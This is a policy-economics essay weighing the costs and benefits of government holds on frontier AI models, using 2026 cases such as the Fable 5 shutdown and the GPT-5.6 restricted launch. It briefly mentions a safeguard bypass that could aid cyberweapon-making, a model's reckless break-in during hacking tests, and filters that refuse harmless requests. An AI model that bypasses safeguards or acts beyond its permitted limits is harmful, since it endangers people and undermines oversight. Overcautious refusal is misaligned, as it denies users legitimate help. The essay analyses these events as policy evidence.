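In the formula for the value of an approval system, D is the loss from delay, and we assumed a value of 5 in the worked examples. To estimate D for a frontier model, we need to know how long the hold lasts, how much better the model is than the best one still available, how many people would have used it, and whether they get the lost benefit back later.

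Patients may have no other treatment while the FDA holds back the first drug for a disease, but nearly everyone keeps the old AI model while a government holds back a new one. Suppose the old model gives people a benefit of 100 a month and the new one would give them 110. With these invented numbers, people lose a benefit of 10 for each month the new model is delayed.

Some of that loss may also be temporary. A company that planned to rewrite its software with the new model can do it a month later and lose little, but a July release is too late for a hospital that the model would have protected from a cyberattack in June.

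### A month in the life of a model

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. If a regulator held every new model for the same period, the public would always use models that much older than the newest ones, and at METR's rate the gap would be:

| Length of hold | Task length of the newest models, compared with those the public can use |
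|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | 6.9 times |

The last two rows show the FDA's review-time goals for priority and standard drugs, counted from when it accepts an application. These ratios exaggerate what people would lose. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can handle tasks three times as long isn't three times as useful to someone who wants a letter translated.

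A month's delay still matters more for an AI model than for a drug, because the model is soon out of date. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, models often last only 10 to 15 months. A 30-day hold takes up 7–10% of that time. A drug that stays useful for ten years would have to be delayed eight to twelve months, about the length of a full FDA review, to lose the same share of its benefit.

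Developers may have even less time to earn their money back. In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball (2026) says they recover much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the question, but his account is plausible.

His point is strongest when a hold falls on only one company. If every model waits 30 days, the rival that will undercut it also arrives 30 days later, and the developer has as long to sell as before. The developer has less time to sell if the government holds only its model, or if foreign developers face no hold. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that the best freely downloadable models may be only a few quarters behind the leading closed ones.

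### What users gain

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the value of generative AI by asking Americans how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The average was $98. In the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, they multiplied this by 82 million regular users and twelve months to get a benefit of about $97 billion for 2024, many times what AI companies earned from it.

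On those figures, losing all generative AI for 30 days would have cost American users about $8 billion. A hold on new models takes away only their improvement over existing ones. If that improvement were worth a tenth as much as the existing models (an invented figure), a 30-day hold on all new models would cost users about $0.8 billion.

People answering such a survey may not know what they would do without the product, and the figure leaves out most of what businesses gain. Many more people use AI now than in 2024, and they use it for harder work, so $0.8 billion is probably too low for the United States today. But nobody has measured how much more users value a new model than the one before it, which matters most for estimating the effect of a delay.

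### Driverless cars

Road deaths are easier to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Fortune report in November 2026.

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If we assume eight miles per ride, including the drive to the passenger, its cars cover about 17 million miles a month. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by the same proportion as injury crashes, a month without them would result in about 0.17 more deaths.

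A different calculation gives a far higher number. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or some 3,300 a month. If driverless cars did all the driving and cut deaths by 82%, they would save about 2,700 people a month. If a new rule delayed the whole spread of driverless cars by a month, slightly fewer miles would be driverless in each later year than without the rule. Over the decades, the additional deaths would add up to the number that driverless cars would prevent in one month at full adoption, or about 2,700.

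The two estimates differ by a factor of about 16,000, although both describe a month's delay. The low one applies if the hold only interrupts today's service, and the high one applies if it delays everything that comes after it. A short hold on one AI model is probably much closer to the low case, because the developer keeps training the next model. But the hold could delay later models if the developer needs to learn from how the public uses this one.

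Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation studied that kind of learning in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars improve as they drive. Learning this way is tolerable because a single crash kills a few people at most.

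The Waymo figures have serious limits. The company did the analysis itself, and the record is too short to measure deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about three in 270 million miles. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, and in November 2026 California barred the company from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. States already license driverless cars under their own rules, so a regulator for frontier models wouldn't necessarily delay the cars.

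### Medicine and computer security

The essay against an FDA for AI lists reading scans, finding drugs and matching patients to trials among the benefits that a hold would postpone. It doesn't estimate the harm from that delay, but we can do so roughly using Gieringer's estimate that a one-year delay to all new drugs would cause 37,000 to 76,000 extra American deaths per decade. If, for illustration, a new model would speed up all drug development by 10%, a 30-day hold would set drug development back by three days. On Gieringer's figure, that means 300 to 600 extra deaths over a decade, assuming researchers never made up the time.

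Ten per cent is a lot for one model to add over its predecessor. The same essay quotes an estimate that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration. Much of that time goes into human trials, which an AI model can't shorten much. The real loss would probably be well below this range. On the other hand, the calculation covers only Americans and only drugs.

A hold can help or harm computer security. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. If defenders get it a month before everyone else, they can repair the worst flaws before criminals have the same tool. This was one aim of the American policy in 2026. But a government can give early access only to the defenders it knows about. A small hospital outside the group has to wait, and its attackers may be using another model that nobody has held back. A hold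 is most useful when it is short, the early group is large, and attackers don't already have access to an equally good model.

### The order of June 2026

The first American holds on frontier models came out of this worry about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI* that the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it.

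President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May. According to The Next Web, the draft required a 90-day review before release. Trump cancelled the signing and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days at most.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, explains how the order is supposed to work. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next step is meant to be a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose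 together, before the general public gets the model. On paper, the order gives the government no approval power, because it states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A voluntary window like this may add less than 30 days to the wait, because a developer that knows about it in advance can hand over a nearly finished model while its staff are still testing it and preparing the launch. Levi and colleagues advise companies to plan for that.

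### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

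Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He also relays the government's reasons from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a working cyberweapon. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.

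Outsiders had trouble judging both the facts and the administration's motive. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter of 14 June in which security researchers asked the government to reconsider. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, includes the opposite view from one researcher, who argues that a company can't complain when a government believes it after it has described its product as a weapon in every press release.

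The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after its users had gone 19 days without it.

Because the order came three days after release, it shows the harm a hold can do, but not the harm an approval system would do. Under an approval system, Anthropic would have known before the launch which tests it had to pass, and nobody would have begun to rely on a model that was then withdrawn overnight. An approval system would also delay harmless models and deter some developers from submitting any, and neither effect can be seen in a single shutdown.

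### What the 19 days achieved and cost

The clearest result was a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in more than 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon's researchers found. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models.

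By the first of those criteria, the hold prevented very little harm. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, all of them could produce the same attack demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. If the finding is right, an attacker could have used another model throughout the 19 days.

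The negotiations also covered only what users could make the model do. They did not reveal the recklessness behind Mythos 5's break-in, which Anthropic disclosed later.

On the other side, people lost access to the model, and it was less useful when they got it back. Anthropic admits that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so more of them go to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that some users had basic biology questions refused. In the terms of the earlier comparison, a filter has its own false-refusal rate, and the hold raised it. The loss from these refusals continues as long as the filter stays as it is, so it could eventually exceed the loss from the shutdown.

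Neither the government nor Anthropic has published an estimate of the total. As an illustration, suppose that 20 million people would have used Fable, and that it was worth 10% more to them than the best model they could still use. Taking the survey value of $98 a month for all generative AI, the loss over 19 days is

20 million × $98 × 10% × 19/30 ≈ $124 million

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them had probably never opened it in the three days it was available. Changing either invented number tenfold changes the estimate tenfold. Businesses that had started to build on Fable would also have lost more per person. The total cost was still most likely small compared with the value of AI as a whole, because people could get most of what they wanted from Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. Those alternatives also limited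 the benefit of the delay, because attackers could use them too.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's hold was closer to pre-market approval because it came before release. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group while they worked out how to test such models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. DW reports that officials worried Russia, China or other foreign powers could use such models to find and exploit software flaws.

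OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its restraint voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because two weeks earlier an order had made Anthropic's newest models unavailable.

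OpenAI also objected that this kind of access process keeps the best tools from users, developers and "cyber defenders" (Cybersecurity Dive). The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government had the model for about six weeks, counting from the first showings to officials, but OpenAI would have spent some of that time on its own preparations anyway. The government probably delayed the release by around two weeks, and what the extra testing found is much less clear than in Anthropic's case.

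### A standard that only some developers have seen

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews, and they met the deadline. Three days later officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others, but did not publish it. Semafor had expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. The standards for the tests are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

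In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Most developers of open models had missed the preview (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the public didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments.

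A regulator can publish its standard for approval and its deadlines without publishing the test questions. There is a case for keeping some of the tests secret, because secret questions stay useful for longer and a list of the hacking skills that worry the government would interest its enemies.

Critics have focused more on this uncertainty than on the length of the holds. The Cato Institute calls the system licensing in disguise. It also dislikes how the FDA works, but says the FDA at least has to give technical reasons under rules Congress wrote, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. On the day Trump signed the order, Cato analyst Juan Londoño had called it "a step in the right direction" but worried that officials could use it against companies they disliked.

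Ball agrees that the order created compulsory licensing in practice. He thought officials would always refuse a general release because they didn't know what would make them comfortable with one. That prediction was too pessimistic, since both models reached the public within about two weeks of his writing it. He also argued that developers improve their safeguards by watching how very large numbers of people use a model. This argument has held up better, since Fable's over-cautious filters were the kind of fault that such use would expose. Ball thinks the danger is real, and blames people inside and around the administration who had spent a year playing it down.

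A hold costs more when nobody knows how long it will last, because the developer has to keep money in reserve and its customers can't plan around the launch. Ball worries about the effect on data centres, which companies are building on the assumption that they can sell the best models to the whole world. Nobody has measured this cost either, and two short holds in one summer did not stop either developer from releasing further models. Publishing the government's standard would be a much cheaper way to reduce this cost than shortening its reviews.

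### Delays in China and Europe

China has required something like approval since 15 August 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register the service. In 2024, guidance from a national standards committee set targets for both kinds of error. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Many of the forbidden answers are political, so the rules protect the government as well as the public.

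The wait was long at first. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August, more than five months later. Some of that time went into improving the product, and the rules took effect only two weeks before the launch. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. China's developers have released some of the world's best open models under this system, so registration hasn't stopped them from competing. But registration applies to services for the Chinese public, and companies may train models and use them internally without it. China's experience is therefore weak evidence about a regulator that would review the most capable models for catastrophic risks.

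In the European Union, AI products have often arrived late although no agency had to approve them. Google's chatbot Bard reached about 180 countries in May 2023 and the EU in July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU less than three months after its first release. Companies attributed many such delays to privacy or competition law, but they may sometimes have waited for commercial reasons or to pressure regulators. Because Europe already had these delays without an approval requirement, comparing approval there with unrestricted release would overstate how much of the delay approval caused.

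The nearest thing to an experiment took place in Italy, where the privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline at the start of April 2023. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later after making changes. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. In their first paper, they found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In a later version, with data on more than 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

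That was an early model, and programmers depend on AI far more now, so the same ban today would probably do more damage. But a hold can do less damage than the number of users suggests, because people find substitutes quickly. In Italy, some users got around the ban. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose sharply, and anyone who used one could keep using ChatGPT.

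## Adding a catastrophic and irreversible loss

Supporters of approval power worry less about a few weeks' delay than about an irreversible catastrophe that could kill most people. They think a regulator facing that risk should set a much stricter standard than it would for drugs. Their argument has five premises, which are best considered separately because they don't all support the same kind of rule.

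### How small a risk a vast loss allows

Under the rule for a single product, a regulator should approve a model only if its probability of danger is below B/(B + L), so the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the loss grows. Suppose we value each of the world's eight billion lives at the usual American figure of $10 million. Human extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If a new model would be worth $10 billion more to the world than the models it replaces (an invented figure), the regulator should refuse it unless its chance of causing extinction is below one in eight million. No existing test could show that a model is that safe, so a regulator who followed the rule literally would refuse every frontier model.

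This calculation sets the benefit of one model against the survival of everyone. AI as a whole might bring far more than $10 billion, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for it. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with the 2% growth that Americans are used to, but carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

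annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth

Here a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American. If the risk is 1% a year, people should continue until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, they should stop when it is worth five years. Americans have already passed that point, so they should never start.

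The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. In the first of the three versions Jones tries, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. In the other two, even infinite wealth could improve life only up to a limit. In his second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start and calculates the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

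| Value of extra wealth | Years of use at a 1% annual risk | Total risk over those years | Largest single gamble | Largest single gamble if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| Falls quickly | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls very quickly | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. Even infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk in the middle row only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

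Jones says he made up the annual risks. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many people would disagree. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the largest acceptable gamble shrinks towards zero as people give more weight to the distant future. Even so, the smallest gamble in the table is more than 100,000 times larger than one in eight million.

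The two results are so far apart because refusing one AI model gives up much less than banning advanced AI permanently. A regulator that refuses a model gives up its improvement over the previous one, and may get that back when a safer version passes. A permanent ban gives up all the benefits of AI in Jones's economic model. The size of a catastrophic loss is therefore a good reason for a strict standard for each release, but a weaker reason for a standard that no model could ever meet, since that would amount to a ban.

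### Waiting in order to learn

Jones leaves out the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an article also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in his code, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

Waiting has a further advantage when a mistake is permanent. Merck could withdraw Vioxx once it knew about the heart attacks, but withdrawing a product doesn't end an epidemic it has already started. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both from 1974, explained why irreversibility matters. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk will build the road too often if they replace the forests' uncertain future value with its average, because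 this ignores what people could find out before deciding. The gain from postponing an irreversible step until people know more is called option value. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its three conditions.

Suppose that a model has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 5,000, and that waiting would cause a loss of 5.

- Releasing it now is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49.
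- Waiting and learning for certain whether it is dangerous is worth 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94.
- Waiting, learning nothing and then releasing it is worth 49 − 5 = 44.

The option value is 50, the difference between the last two figures. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if people don't learn in the meantime. A real review provides only partial information. If it caught 20% of dangerous models and never refused a safe one, waiting would be worth 54 and would still beat immediate release. If it also refused a tenth of the safe models, waiting would be worth only 44, and the review would have to catch about 30% of the dangerous models to justify the wait.

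Arrow and Fisher treated option value as a reduction in the benefit of an irreversible step, so a planner may still take the step if the remaining benefit is large enough. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open. A government can keep some options open without refusing any model, for example by training inspectors before it needs them.

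The case for waiting is weakest when we can learn only by releasing the product. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that an oil company's uncertainty about how much oil lies under the sea is a reason to drill a little, because it can't find out without drilling. But they think most uncertainty about environmental damage is different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Frontier AI developers learn in both ways. They find out from mass use which filters are too strict, but the recklessness of Mythos 5 showed up in Anthropic's own hacking tests. Fisher and Hanemann add that whether to wait depends on how much development it takes to learn. A few exploratory wells may be enough, and a release to a few thousand users may reveal much of what a full release would.

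Many AI failures are also reversible. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline almost at once, faster than anyone could clear a drug from pharmacies and homes. A developer can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but not with one whose files people have copied. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies liable for harm works better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. But no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and the victims might not be alive to sue.

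*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of waiting to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and add others as confidence grows.

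In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology causes a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology couldn't give it up. The best path to full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If the damage is small compared with output, adoption should instead be faster when progress is faster. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because part of the harm falls on others.

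Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. With their numbers, 20 years without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%, but 30 days lowers it only to 19.9%. A 30-day hold is therefore worth little unless people use it to run informative tests.

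### Small risks that add up

A drug regulator can make up for one terrible error, although it may take hundreds of good decisions to offset another Vioxx. After human extinction there would be no later decisions. Suppose each frontier model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers release 50 of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A regulator who considered each model on its own might find a 0.1% risk acceptable and approve all 50. A review that caught 80% of the dangerous models would reduce the total risk to about 1%, while one that caught 20% would reduce it only to 3.9%.

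This sum assumes that the risks are independent. But frontier models come from a few developers who use similar methods, so if the first 20 are harmless, the next is probably safer than it seemed. In the extreme case, either all 50 models are dangerous or none is, and the total risk is 0.1% instead of 4.9%. The real risk is probably between those figures. A record of harmless releases is strong evidence that a minor update is safe, but much weaker evidence for a model that can do something its predecessors couldn't.

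Delaying superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, also prolongs exposure to other dangers it might help prevent, such as pandemics and wars. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined, and to raise it if AI isn't. For example, if other threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the extinction risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity in this kind of calculation.

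### People who never agreed to the risk

Patients usually agree to take a new drug, and they benefit if it works. A frontier model's developer and customers get much of its benefit, but a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used it, including people in countries that had no say in its release. Safety rules often protect bystanders more strictly than volunteers. International radiation guidelines, for instance, allow a nuclear worker an average dose of 20 millisieverts a year but a member of the public only 1.

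Yet patients who die while a useful technology is on hold didn't agree to the hold either. A rule that required everyone's consent would forbid both releasing the technology and holding it back. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with ten years left would live longer on average with a launch, even if it carried up to a 67% chance of immediate death. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25%. Jones similarly notes that poor people have more to gain from higher living standards than rich people.

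The lack of consent therefore matters more for who should decide than for how strict they should be. A developer gains far more from a release than its share of the possible harm, so it is a poor judge of the risk others should bear. Binder also finds it worrying that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. An elected government has a better claim to decide, at least for its own citizens.

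### Unknown probabilities and fat tails

The examples so far give exact probabilities to something that has never happened. The economist Martin Weitzman thought that not knowing such probabilities was itself a reason for precaution. His *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that this uncertainty tends to produce a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

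Suppose a loss above 1,000 has a 1% chance, and a loss ten times larger is always ten times less likely. Losses between 1,000 and 10,000 then add as much to the average as losses between 10,000 and 100,000, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount again. Wherever an analyst stops counting, the losses left out add more to the average than the losses included. If a loss ten times larger were always a hundred times less likely, the analyst could safely stop early.

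In Weitzman's example, the loss comes from global warming. He used 22 studies to estimate a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils could release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers wildly uncertain. He argued that we can't give the extremes a negligible probability, because we can learn little from past experience about conditions that nobody has experienced. In his model the expected loss then has no limit unless the analyst puts some finite value on the survival of civilisation, and the recommended policy depends heavily on that value. His reasoning seems to apply to AI at least as well, because climate scientists can study millions of years of past climates while AI researchers have only a few years of incidents.

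In his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the general principle that governments should act against any possible harm, because government action usually creates other risks and the principle would forbid that action too. He does favour extra precautions against catastrophic risks, but he wants governments to take the costs of those precautions into account.

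In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) doubts that Weitzman's result applies to many real problems. The result holds only if the tail is very fat and people treat the approach of zero consumption as infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. Nordhaus also examined past collapses in consumption and found that their distribution did not seem to have a fat enough tail to produce the result.

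His asteroid example illustrates a wider objection that anyone could dictate public policy by imagining a vast loss and giving it a tiny probability. Limiting the size of the loss, as with the $80 quadrillion above, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A regulator could also ignore every risk below some level, as builders ignore the rarest earthquakes, but 50 such risks might together be too large to ignore.

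The objection holds for a risk of one in a trillion, but many AI researchers think the risk from AI is much higher. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median estimate of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, was about 10%. Spread evenly over 100 models, that is about 0.1% per model. The researchers may be badly wrong, but a regulator who takes a one-in-a-thousand risk seriously is not being unreasonable. The objection applies equally to opponents of regulation who imagine an unlikely disaster that only the refused model could have prevented.

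### When delay is irreversible too

People who die during a delay can't benefit from what comes after it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for decades, thinks this makes superintelligence more like surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette. He assumes that the average person now has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

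(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So any risk below 97% would be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may be better still if safety research lowers the risk. If the chance of extinction starts at 20% and halves every year, Bostrom's equations give a best delay of about 2.6 years, when the risk is 3.4%. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, when the risk is still 19%. Slower progress justifies a shorter wait because each extra year adds too little safety to make up for the deaths during that year.

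Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can test the finished system. He therefore suggests building it quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan fits a review before release better than a ban on development. He thinks requiring systems to meet safety standards before deployment might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise standards could be hard to write.

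These results depend on counting only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and came close to the opposite conclusion. A civilisation that could last for billions of years loses very little of its future by waiting, so he calculated that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the newer view is the correct one.

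The 170,000 daily deaths are also a poor measure of the harm done by a short hold on one model, because few of those people would have lived if the model had come out a month sooner.

A hold that never ends is a bigger worry. Bostrom warns that officials could keep postponing a launch because there is a reason to wait a little longer each time the date arrives. The long gap in American reactor licensing looked much like a ban, although no law imposed one. The option value of waiting therefore depends on the regulator's willingness to approve later. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 5,000, waiting for perfect tests is better than immediate release unless the chance that approval never comes is above 45%. If the tests catch only a fifth of the dangerous models, immediate release is better once that chance exceeds about 8%.

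### The risk that approval itself adds

A refusal may also move the danger somewhere else. Displacement is activity that a refusal shifts to another developer, to another country, or to the inside of a company where the regulator can't see it. If r is the catastrophic risk that the approval system itself adds for each model submitted, the value of the system becomes

V = [q(1 − m) − r]L − (1 − q)fB − D

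The term in brackets is the risk the review removes minus the risk it adds. As L grows, false refusals and delay matter less, until only the sign of that term matters.

Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous (q = 0.001) and the review misses 80% of those (m = 0.8), which is poor but possible given how weak the tests are. The review then removes a risk of 0.0002 per model. With the earlier invented values of B = 100, f = 10% and D = 5, its value per model is:

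| Risk the system adds (r) | L = 100,000 | L = 1 million | L = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 185 | 1,985 |
| 0.0001 | −5 | 85 | 985 |
| 0.0003 | −25 | −115 | −1,015 |

In the last row, the system does more harm as the possible catastrophe gets bigger. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity should therefore oppose that system more strongly than someone who expects only ordinary accidents. Better tests would change this, because a review that missed only 20% of dangerous models would remove a risk of 0.0008, which outweighs the 0.0003.

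Small effects can make r that large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one review in ten causes a careful developer to lose its lead, and that the rival who overtakes it builds dangerous models 0.4% of the time instead of 0.1%. Then r is 0.1 × (0.004 − 0.001), or 0.0003.

Bostrom lists several ways in which a pause could increase the danger. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret. An exemption for national security would favour military projects, which may be less open and worse at safety. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, creating an "overhang" that leads AI to advance suddenly when the pause ends. McAleese also writes that an overhang or a war could increase the risk from AI.

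A developer that can't release a model might also use it more heavily inside the company, for instance to design the next one. Outsiders would then have less chance to notice its faults. A rule about public release would not cover this internal use, as with the prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

But r can also be negative. Developers in a race may skip safety work because a rival would use the time to get ahead. If all of them have to pass the same review, a careful developer falls behind less. If this reduced the share of dangerous models from 0.1% to 0.07%, r would be −0.0003, and the slower race would prevent more harm than the weak tests did. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were close to building dangerous systems and neither was ahead, they might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres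 were idle.

No one has measured r. Drug regulation offers some evidence that strict rules push activity elsewhere, since American companies took many of their first human trials abroad in the 1970s. But a risky trial in Europe endangered few people in the United States, whereas an AI catastrophe could cross any border. Nordhaus argues, using asteroids as an example, that if no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a regulator can't take credit for refusing a dangerous model if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous one.

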